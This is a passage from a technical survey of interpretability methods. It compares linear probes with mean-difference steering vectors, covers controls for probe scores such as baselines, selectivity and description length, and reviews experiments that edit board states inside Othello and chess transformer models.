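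A simple calculation accounts for most of the pattern. Suppose the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which $w_\lambda$ reaches the permitted side effect, and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ is the same for the mean difference, then the relative effect should be about

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

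At the probe end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which is not enough to make up for the poor alignment. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, but they underestimated the intermediate directions for sentiment and most of the values in Gemma.

The results have limits that matter for board models. The directions come from a formula, so they are only proxies for trained probes. Because there were fewer examples than dimensions, the direction with the smallest $\lambda$ is the part of the mean difference that lies outside the variation in the sample, not a true Fisher discriminant. The side-effect measure covers only next-token prediction on neutral sentences, so it could miss damage to the task itself. A change in log-likelihood also may not change the model's answer.

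Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, and the methods' results were closer on this task. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The best reading direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

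### Why some probes edit better

*CausalGym* gives the clearest evidence on the other side. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks in nine language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A typical task uses the pair "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". Instead of adding a vector of chosen strength, they copied one component of the activation from one sentence into the other. With $x_b$ for the activation of the sentence under edit, $x_s$ for that of its partner and $a$ for a direction of length 1, the edited activation is

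$$x_b + \big(a \cdot x_s - a \cdot x_b\big)\,a$$

The score is the change in the log-odds of the partner's verb. In the largest model, trained probes scored 3.42, mean differences 2.91, discriminants 0.27 and random directions 0.01. Probes beat mean differences in all nine models, both before and after Arora and colleagues subtracted each method's score on a control task where the correct next words were arbitrary, such as "dog" and "give". Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction specifically to change the output, scored 9.95 in the largest model. But it also did well on the control task, and in the six largest models, subtracting the control score eliminated its advantage over probes.

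This edit uses $a$ twice, first to measure the difference between the two sentences' activations and then to write it back. If $a$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the actual difference, the measurement captures a share $\cos\theta$ of it, and writing it back along $a$ reduces the movement along the actual difference to $\cos^2\theta$ of the full amount. At a cosine of 0.3, that is 9%. A researcher adding a vector can make up for poor alignment by scaling the vector up, but the copying edit has no adjustable strength. This probably explains much of the discriminant's near-total failure.

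It does not explain why trained probes beat mean differences. The trained probes may have lain somewhere between the discriminant and the mean difference, where Sadeghi and Becker often found the strongest steering. Arora and colleagues also reported the better of two probe settings for the larger models, and they set no limit on side effects, so the probes' advantage might have come partly from disturbing other things. The two studies agree that the discriminant edits worse than the mean difference in most of their comparisons, but they disagree about whether the best direction is the mean difference itself or one between it and the discriminant.

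The instruction-conflict study at first seems to be evidence against contrastive methods. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama follow the developer's instruction on four of their conflicts. Their contrastive "mass-mean" direction separated the outcomes best but steered badly. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable responses. The mass-mean direction raised this only to 15.6% and introduced refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

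However, the mass-mean direction in this study is a discriminant, the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance. The raw mean difference gave the worst readings of the three, and the study did not steer with it. The penalty on the discriminant was only $10^{-6}$. This is about $10^{-4}\tau$ on the scale of the within-class variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same Llama model, though at a different layer and on different texts, which puts it beyond the probe end of the range they tested. The discriminant had an average cosine of 0.022 with the mean difference, not much more than two random vectors would have in 4,096 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker's results would lead us to expect the discriminant's failure.

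The success of the averaged probes needs a different explanation. At one fixed strength, the four probes scored only 11% to 26% individually, while their average scored 39.5%. Suppose each probe has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.5 and a part specific to its own conflict, with the shared and specific parts all perpendicular to one another. Averaging four such probes keeps the shared part and halves the length of the specific part, so the cosine with the shared direction rises from 0.5 to about 0.76. Averaging over contrast pairs similarly reduces the effect of quirks in individual pairs. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one model and four conflicts, and two of the eight combinations of conflict and side did not respond. The score has to account for output quality, because one setting appeared to reach 27.6% compliance even though 98.3% of its responses were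 repetition loops.

### When neither method works

For some properties, the choice of method makes no difference. Nwadike and colleagues looked for a direction that would steer their small arithmetic model toward correct answers. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the model's working. They then steered with probe vectors, mean-difference vectors and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely. In sets of 256 problems, the best mean-difference result corrected five wrong answers but made four correct ones wrong. The directly trained vector corrected five and spoiled three, and a probe vector applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Changing the layer, token position, strength or sign gave no consistent improvement, and more frequent steering usually spoiled more answers.

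The directly trained vector also failed, so a better choice between probe and contrast would probably not have helped. Strengthening the judgement "this line of working will succeed" does not determine which numbers the model should combine next. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered three models towards "I don't know". Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers for which the model could sometimes produce the right one, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The state of a board square differs from correctness because the rules determine which moves become legal when the square changes, so failures to steer correctness are weak evidence about editing a board.

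### Deleting a chess piece

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, come closest to comparing the methods on a board. They trained a 12-layer chess model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each square is one token, so the move "e2e4" is two. In each test, they took the square with the highest probability as the model's next token and tried to delete the piece on it by subtracting that piece's probe vector from the activations. They scored the edit by the share of the model's probability that fell on legal continuations. Every vector had the same length relative to the activation.

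| Vector added | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 99.7 |
| None | piece deleted | 41.0 |
| Linear probe | piece deleted | 88.8 |
| Activation from six tokens later | original | 55.0 |
| Activation from six tokens later | later position | 62.0 |

The unedited model scores 41.0% on the edited board because other pieces can usually move too. The probe edit more than doubles that. A random vector of the same length hardly changes the legality of the model's moves and leaves its top choice the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe vector, so the vector's length alone does not explain the effect.

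The result for later activations is harder to interpret. Davis and colleagues call this condition "patching", but they added the later activation to the current one instead of replacing the current one, so the sum mixes two boards. Six tokens are almost always three single moves, so the added activation also comes from the opponent's turn. Such a mixture should score low on both boards, so the low scores are not evidence against patching in general.

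Davis and colleagues also made vectors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each SAE had 12,288 directions, called latents. One vector came from a linear probe trained on the latents, and another from contrasting the average latents with and without the piece. Both scored only slightly above the 41.0% scored with no edit. The improvement was statistically significant over about 400,000 edits, but they judged it too small to be useful.

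That is not a fair test of a contrast on raw activations. Write an activation as $x = Df(x) + b + e$, where $f(x)$ holds the latents, $D$ turns them back into activation space, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. Converting a contrast between latents back into activation space gives

$$D\big(\bar f^+ - \bar f^-\big) = \Delta\mu - \big(\bar e^+ - \bar e^-\big)$$

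where the bars are averages over positions with and without the piece. The result is the ordinary mean difference minus anything about the piece that the SAE left in its error. If the SAE discards most of the information about a piece, the contrast loses it too, and rescaling the vector to a standard length then amplifies whatever remains.

The SAEs seem to have discarded a lot of information. Probes on the latents read the board no better than an ordinary probe after layer 3, and mostly worse than a probe on the model's initial token and position vectors. The trained and contrastive vectors both failed once they passed through the SAE, which suggests that the SAE was the cause but doesn't show how a raw mean difference would have done.

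Results with SAEs also depend on how researchers choose the latents. *AxBench* found that simple baselines steer language models better than SAEs do. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, and scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that the benchmark uses as a reference.

### Single squares

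A literature search found no study that edits the same single squares with both a probe vector and a mean difference of raw activations. The Othello edits all use vectors from probes. *MetaOthello* and Nanda et al. add probe directions to the activations, and Lee et al. use either ordinary probe rows or the vectors of their tensor product probe. Karvonen and Davis et al. also use probe vectors to edit boards, but subtract them.

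Hazineh and colleagues come closest to an alternative to adding a probe's weights, because their method looks for a direction to write along. They take the board that a probe reads, change it, and train a second linear map to find an activation that the probe would read as the new board. Inverting all the readers together can give vectors quite different from the readers themselves. In the two-square example of the previous section, inverting the clean readers $w_a$ and $w_b$ together gives $u$ and $v$, the directions along which the model stores the two facts. But the activation has 512 dimensions and the probe has far fewer readouts, so many activations fit the same board, and the result depends on how the second map is trained.

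The missing comparison would take little compute to run on Othello-GPT. For every square, a researcher can compute both a mine-minus-yours probe direction and a mean difference balanced for move number from the same stored activations. A fair test would flip discs with each vector, at strengths that equally disturb the moves whose legality the flip should not affect. Measuring that disturbance with the probe's own readings of the other squares would favour whichever vector suited the probe.

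The angle between the probe vector and the mean difference would give a first indication of the result. The Othello data has far more samples than dimensions, so the covariance is much easier to estimate than in the language-model studies, and an Othello probe may lie closer to the mean difference than the discriminants in those studies did. If the cosine is near 1, the choice of method will hardly matter for editing. If it is near 0.3, Sadeghi and Becker's formula predicts that the probe vector will have less than half the effect of the mean difference, unless the edit along it can be more than about 1.7 times as large for the same disturbance.

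## What can a high probe score show by itself?

A linear probe recovers the board state from Othello-GPT's activations with 99.6% accuracy, but that score depends on the probe and the test data as well as the model. A score can be high because most squares are easy to guess, because the answer is easy to get from the move list, or because the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself. Researchers have a control for each of these, but none of the controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.

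### Guessing without the activations

The crudest baseline always guesses the most common state. In Othello this is "empty", which is right for about 47% of squares over a whole game. (Li and colleagues give the error rate of this guess as 52.95% in one place and 47% in another. Counting discs shows that the first figure is the correct one.)

A better guess takes account of the move number, since most squares are empty early in the game and occupied late in it. Nanda and colleagues found each square's most common state at each move in 60,000 training games. Always guessing that state was correct 61.8% of the time, without using any of the moves in the game being tested. The mine/yours probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with 61.8%, rather than the 33% one might expect with three possible states.

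In chess, the place in the game text reveals similar information, because most pieces start on known squares and stay there for a while. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the board with a sparse autoencoder on activations after the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little about the board. The F1 score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out. The linear probe's F1 score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 without those pieces and blank squares.

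### Untrained networks

A probe's score on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much comes from the input and the architecture, since that copy has learned nothing. Li and colleagues' linear probe, with colour labels, was about 73.3% accurate after the first layer of an untrained network. Random attention heads still mix the vectors of earlier moves into each position, and a linear probe can often detect which moves those were. The score is about what a probe would get if it could detect only which squares are occupied.

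Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% accuracy for probes on an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" would have done better, so these probes probably did not train properly. The figure from Li and colleagues is a higher baseline. If it also holds roughly for mine/yours labels, training the network accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 99.6% accuracy, rather than the 65 implied by Nanda and colleagues' baseline.

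A probe can score as high on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences for which the ideal prediction can be computed exactly. The models' predictions were close to ideal, and a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs from their activations with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on task difficulty. Probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did a baseline that saw only the last four tokens. The probe results were therefore no evidence that the models had learned to represent those beliefs.

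*Inside the Loop* (2026) found the opposite in transformers that follow a chain of links between nodes. On an untrained model, probe accuracy for the intermediate nodes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance. A random network doesn't follow the links, so probes can't read the intermediate nodes from its activations. Othello falls between these two cases, because probes on a random network can recover which squares are occupied but not who owns the discs.

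### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe might itself learn the task from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens when probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

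| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes read the real tags about equally well, but the large nonlinear probe could memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also reveal differences between networks when probe accuracy is similar. Linear probes scored 96.3% on an untrained network, with a selectivity of 20.6, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 31.4. The probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

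On the untrained network, Li and colleagues' nonlinear Othello probe had an error rate of about 26%, hardly better than the linear probe's. If the probe could have learned to replay the game from traces of the moves, it should have done so there too. This suggests that it did not get its high score on the trained network that way.

Hewitt and Liang's control task does not transfer directly to Othello. The obvious version gives each of the 60 possible moves a random label and trains the probe to predict the label of the latest move. With only 60 moves and 512 dimensions, a linear probe could fit any such labels almost perfectly, as long as the activation still shows which move came last. The probe's selectivity would be close to zero, even though it cannot compute a single flip. A similar problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model instead of training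 a separate classifier. A representation that identifies a word is enough to look up the word's random tag. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, so by Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite.

A better control keeps the pattern that a probe might exploit and destroys everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of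 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

For Othello, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels for E4 among positions with the same move number. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how often E4 is mine, yours or empty at each move, so with enough data it should score no more than about 61.8%. The real probe's selectivity would then be about 38 points.

### Why the amount of information is the wrong measure

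Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks more fundamentally. They argue that to measure how much information a representation contains, researchers should use the best probe they can train, because a weaker one gives a worse estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to penalise a probe for being able to memorise.

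But the amount of information turns out to say nothing about what a model has learned. Let $M$ be the move list, $B$ the board and $X$ an activation. The network computes $X$ from $M$ alone, and processing data cannot add information about anything else, so

$$I(B; X) \le I(B; M) = H(B)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(B)$ is the total uncertainty about the board. The equality on the right holds because the moves determine the board completely. So no activation can hold more information about the board than the move list does, however well the network is trained.

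An untrained network's activations may hold as much information about the game as a trained network's. If every move list produces a different activation, which is likely even with random weights, a probe with unlimited computing power could work out the moves, replay the game, and score 100% on either network. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion for language models and suggest that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, rather than how much is there.

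Restricting the probe to linear functions is one way to define ease. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses a more general definition, in which the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$\mathcal V$ is the family of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. The first term is the lowest average log-loss that a probe from this family can achieve without $X$, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with $X$. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes.

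An activation can contain information that a linear probe can't use. Suppose an activation records whose turn it is and whether a disc belongs to the player to move, with all four combinations equally common. The activation then contains one bit about the disc's colour, but a linear probe can use none of it, because colour is the product of the two facts when each is coded as +1 or −1. If a later layer computed that product and wrote it along its own direction, the usable information would rise to one bit.

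Linear extraction is a sensible standard for a transformer because each layer normalises its input and then applies linear maps to it. If a linear probe can extract a fact, a single neuron in the next layer could extract it in much the same way, but a high probe score alone does not show that any neuron does.

Description length also measures ease, without requiring the researcher to choose a probe size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, which she must send to the other in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends the first block of labels without help from a model. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, blocks $D_1, \dots, D_S$ and $n_1$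 examples in the first block, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\ \sum_{i \in D_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks gives to the true label. A probe that needs many examples makes costly predictions in the early blocks, so a fact that is hard to extract gives a long code even if the final probe is accurate. For an Othello square, sending a label without a model costs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Once the probe gives the true state a probability of 0.99, the cost drops to about 0.015 bits.

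Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A second version, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. By both measures, the random tags took more than five times as much effort to extract, although the accuracies differed by less than six points.

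### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe score is easier to interpret between two reference points. Garg calls them the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the best prediction of the target $T$ from a restricted description $O$ of the input, and the ceiling is the best prediction from the full input $I$. For a numerical target,

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

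The gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe on the model's activations recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For categories such as the state of a square, accuracy replaces $R^2$.

The ceiling matters when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. In one of Garg's tests, a small transformer combined the results of several noisy studies. When the studies became noisier, the probe's $R^2$ for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The lower $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that the representation got worse. The ceiling for Karvonen's chess-skill probe is unknown, because nobody knows how well the moves alone reveal a player's strength. If we take the 70% accuracy on untrained models as the floor, the probe's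 90.5% recovers 68% of the headroom with a ceiling of 100%, but 82% with a ceiling of 95%.

For Othello, the highest possible probe accuracy is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg used three baselines, each with more information than the one before, but none of them simulates disc flips.

| What the floor contains | Floor, mine/yours (%) | Linear probe's share of headroom (%) | Floor, colours (%) | Linear probe's share of headroom (%) |
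|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 62 | 96 | 62 | 33 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 66 | 96 | 66 | 24 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 81 | 92 | 80 | −30 |

The lowest floor agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues obtained from the same information. The highest floor describes the board as if discs never flipped, so the gap between it and a perfect score is the part of the board that depends on flips. Garg's linear mine/yours probe scored 98.6%, which recovers 92% of this part, after training on only about 4,700 positions per square. At the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues reached, the share would be about 98%.

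With colour labels, the linear probe scores below the highest floor, which fits Garg's other finding that the activations add nothing to a linear prediction from disc placement. The −30% figure exaggerates the shortfall because that floor comes from boosted decision trees, which are more powerful than a linear probe. Against a linear floor, Garg's figure is −7%.

The result for mine/yours labels is the strongest evidence from probe scores alone that Othello-GPT computes the effect of flips. But the strength of this evidence depends on what the floor leaves out. Garg notes that including a rough heuristic for flips would raise the floor and lower the probe's share. A model could also reach nearly the right board through many such heuristics without applying the flipping rule in general.

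Held-out games also test a probe only on the kind of game it was trained on. Cao and colleagues, citing Vafa and colleagues, report that the Othello model trained on championship games produces mostly invalid games after someone replaces a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. They conclude that a model can score near-perfectly on move legality and board decoding while still having memorised statistics. The example doesn't quite support this, because neither score was near-perfect for that model, as earlier sections noted. But it does show why researchers should also test probes on unusual games.

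### How often is the whole board right?

Accuracy per square can make a readout look more complete than it is. If a probe is right on each square with probability 0.996 and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 64 right is

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

Small differences in accuracy per square become large differences per board. The probes on Karvonen's two chess models classify 99.1% and 99.6% of squares correctly. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, they would get 56% and 77% of boards fully correct, so almost a quarter of boards would contain at least one mistake even at the higher accuracy.

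The errors in a game model are probably not independent. A probe that misses one flip may misclassify several discs in the same line, and the Othello probes make more errors late in the game. When errors cluster, fewer boards contain them, so the share of perfect boards should be somewhat above the 77% expected from independent errors. However the errors are distributed, the share must be at least 74.4%, because an error rate of 0.4% means an average of 0.256 wrong squares per board, so at most 25.6% of boards can contain an error.

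*R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026), a computer vision paper, provides a check on the conversion from per-square to whole-board accuracy. Its system reads chess positions from images and gets 99.57% of squares right. If errors were independent, 75.9% of boards would be entirely correct, and the measured figure was 76.61%. *Chess-World-Model* measures whole-board accuracy directly, counting a board as correct only when all 64 squares are. The main transformer in that benchmark scored 81.25%, which corresponds to about 99.7% per square if errors are independent.

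Whole-board accuracy is the more relevant measure for some questions about legal moves, because one wrong disc can change whether a move is legal. But when a probe misclassifies a square, the model may still represent that square correctly in a form that the probe decodes poorly.

### Removing the directions and retraining

A high score also doesn't show whether the probe has found the only readable record of a square or one of several. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a mine/yours/empty probe for each square on activations after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes scored 99.4% on another 10,000. They then zeroed the activations' components along the probe's two directions for a square and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random, and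 they conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

If a second record had remained in linear form after the deletion, the new probe should have scored well again. The result therefore suggests that one pair of directions per square captures nearly everything a linear probe can read at that layer.

The exact figure is questionable. Always guessing "empty" is right about 47% of the time, and a probe that can still estimate the move number should approach 62%. If Singh and colleagues averaged accuracy equally over the three states, a constant guess would score 33%, but estimating the move number should still raise that score. The new probe may not have trained properly, which would make the test less conclusive than it looks.

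A new probe's accuracy can also miss a signal that survives deletion. In the two-square example from the section on why the methods differ, the activation is $h = a\,u + b\,v$ and the clean reader for $a$ is $w_a = (1, -0.75)$. Deleting the component along $w_a$ leaves one number, $0.6a + b$, which still depends on $a$. A logistic regression trained on this number gets $a$ right on two of the four boards, which is chance accuracy, but moving its threshold would make it right on three. Deleting the component along the mean difference $u$ leaves $0.8b$, which does not depend on $a$. The mean difference is therefore the better direction to delete when the facts are uncorrelated. With either direction, researchers should report the new probe's log-loss as well as its accuracy.

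Uniqueness in this sense is also a narrow claim. If a model writes the same fact along two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ in one activation, their sum is $a\,d_1 + a\,d_2 = a(d_1 + d_2)$, which is a single direction to a linear probe. Deleting it removes both copies, so the test cannot show whether one part of the network wrote the fact or several did. The model might also hold the board state in a nonlinear form, or keep enough information at earlier token positions for later layers to recompute it.

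The test also does not show whether the model uses the directions. Singh and colleagues gave the reduced activations to a new probe, not to the model's remaining layers, so the model never had to choose a move without those directions.

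## What happens when the board inside the model is edited?

A probe can read the board from a model's activations even if later layers don't use it. To test whether they do, researchers edit the board in the activations and check which moves the model then predicts.

A board edit starts with a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. In the example from the first section, the game is the single move E3 and the edit changes E4 from black to white. The researcher leaves the move list unchanged, runs the model on it up to a chosen layer, alters the activation at the last position to represent the new state, and then runs the remaining layers. After 30 moves, an eight-layer model has computed 240 activations, and an edit directly alters at most eight of them.

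The score is the error count described earlier, which compares the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. The baseline, called the null intervention, is the unedited model's error count against the same board. In the example, an unedited model's top five moves wrongly include F3 and miss at least one of the three newly legal moves, so its error count is between two and six.

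Both lists have N moves, so every wrongly included move comes with an omitted one, and any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means that at most 6% of cases contain an error.

### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues made the first such edits using their nonlinear probe. Training a probe adjusts its weights to fit the activations. For an edit, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activation instead, repeating the step

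$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board with the new state, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between that board and the probe's output $p(x)$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The activation moves in the direction that most quickly brings the probe's output closer to the new state.

A single edit of this kind often did not last. In one case, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe was reading its true colour again. The model stopped correcting the disc only when they repeated the edit at later layers, so they edited the last token position after a starting layer and again after every later layer.

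The 2025 paper on world models by Li and colleagues explains why repeating the edit across layers helps. Attention heads in later layers still read the unedited earlier positions and bring information about the true game back into the last position. In principle, a researcher could instead edit every position at a single layer, but the earlier positions describe earlier boards, so the edits would have to form a consistent false history. For some edited boards, no legal sequence of moves exists.

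Starting the edits at layer 4 worked best. On 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach, the average error fell from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 that legal play cannot reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorized games cannot explain the second result. It also suggests that the later layers work from the states of individual squares, since they could not have learned what follows from such a board as a whole.

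To find out which discs matter to a particular move, Li and colleagues also edited each disc in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, the drop was large for the discs that make the move legal and small for most others. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the disc next to the new one mattered. This matches the rules, because the move traps nothing in that line if the neighbouring disc changes sides, but if a disc further along changes sides, the move still traps the discs in between. When a move trapped discs along two lines, an edit that broke one line left the move legal, and the model still predicted it.

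### Editing by adding one vector

For a linear probe, the gradient step has a simple form. If $w_c$ is the probe's row for state $c$ and $p_c$ is the probability it gives that state, the step towards "mine" is

$$\alpha\Big(w_{\text{mine}} - \sum_c p_c\, w_c\Big)$$

When the probe assigns probability 1 to the disc being "yours", the first step adds the fixed vector $\alpha(w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{yours}})$, which suggests that the repeated calculation might be unnecessary.

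Nanda and colleagues tested this on the same released model. They added the direction for the new state to the activation at every layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, and scored the edits the same way. They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
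| Same test, after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo the latest flip | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

Adding a vector works as well as gradient descent for flipping discs and better for erasing them. With vector addition, at most 1% of erasures contain a mistake. Erasing a disc is a demanding test because the square's token is still in the move list (unless it is one of the central four), and an occupied square never becomes empty in a real game.

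The last row uses a different direction. The model's activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues picked one of those discs at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction. If the model uses this information, it should treat the disc as still belonging to the player about to move. The edit removed about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for ordinary flips. This reduction is hard to attribute to the "flipped" direction alone, because a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved. A probe for "flipped" may therefore have partly learned "yours" on the same square.

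The error count can also overstate how well an edit worked. A newly legal move counts as predicted if it ranks above the illegal ones, however small its probability. Baldwin notes that in Nanda's first experiments, newly legal moves received much lower probabilities than moves that were legal both before and after the edit. This is less of a concern for the gradient edits, because Li and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from an even spread over the legal moves and found a similar improvement.

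*MetaOthello* repeated the vector edits on newly trained models, at all eight layers and with one fixed strength that was not fully optimised. Some of the models had learned two variants of the game, and in those a probe trained on one variant could edit the board of the other nearly as well as the matching probe. For ordinary Othello and a variant that deletes trapped discs, the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. A direction can evidently differ considerably from the matching one and still produce the right moves, so a successful edit does not show that a probe has found the exact direction the model uses. A benchmark of this kind could therefore give similar scores to a probe vector and a mean difference that point in noticeably different directions.

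### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen applied the method to chess models trained on human games. He let the model choose a move, such as a pawn from C2 to C3, and then removed that pawn from the activations by subtracting a linear probe's vector for "my pawn on C2", leaving the game text unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

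| Legal moves (%) | True board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

After the edit, the model treats the deleted piece's square as empty at least some of the time. In the 16-layer model, the legal rate is 6.6 percentage points higher on the edited board than on the true one, so at least 6.6% of its moves are legal only if the piece is gone. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%. An example would be a queen moving from D3 to C2, where the pawn still stands on the true board. An edit that merely discouraged moves with the deleted piece would also contribute to the rise from about 41% to 90% or more, because the test deletes the piece the model was about to move. But such an edit would leave the other moves legal on the true board,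 and the first column shows that many were not.

The edits were less clean than in Othello. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on C2, a probe no longer found it there, but the model's other pawns had also become less distinct. This damage may cause some of the remaining 8% to 10% of illegal moves. He also tried adding the vector for an empty square, which worked, but not as well as only subtracting the piece's vector.

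### Which layer to edit

Karvonen obtained his best results by editing several layers, but he also edited the 8-layer model at one layer at a time.

| Layer edited | Success (%) | Difference from the unedited model's 41.0% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

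(His text calls the best layer 4, presumably because it counts from zero.)

An edit at layer 1 or 2 scores worse than no edit, so it must be damaging the model. An edit at layer 8 scores almost the same as no edit, which suggests that the move is already determined by then. Only edits in the middle of the network change the board early enough to affect the move.

Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello with a different kind of edit. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the model on one, and used a second linear map, trained to invert the probe, to change the resulting activation to represent the board after the other. If the edit works, the model's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives when the other move is played. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they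 had no visible effect, although the probe there reads 99.5% of squares correctly.

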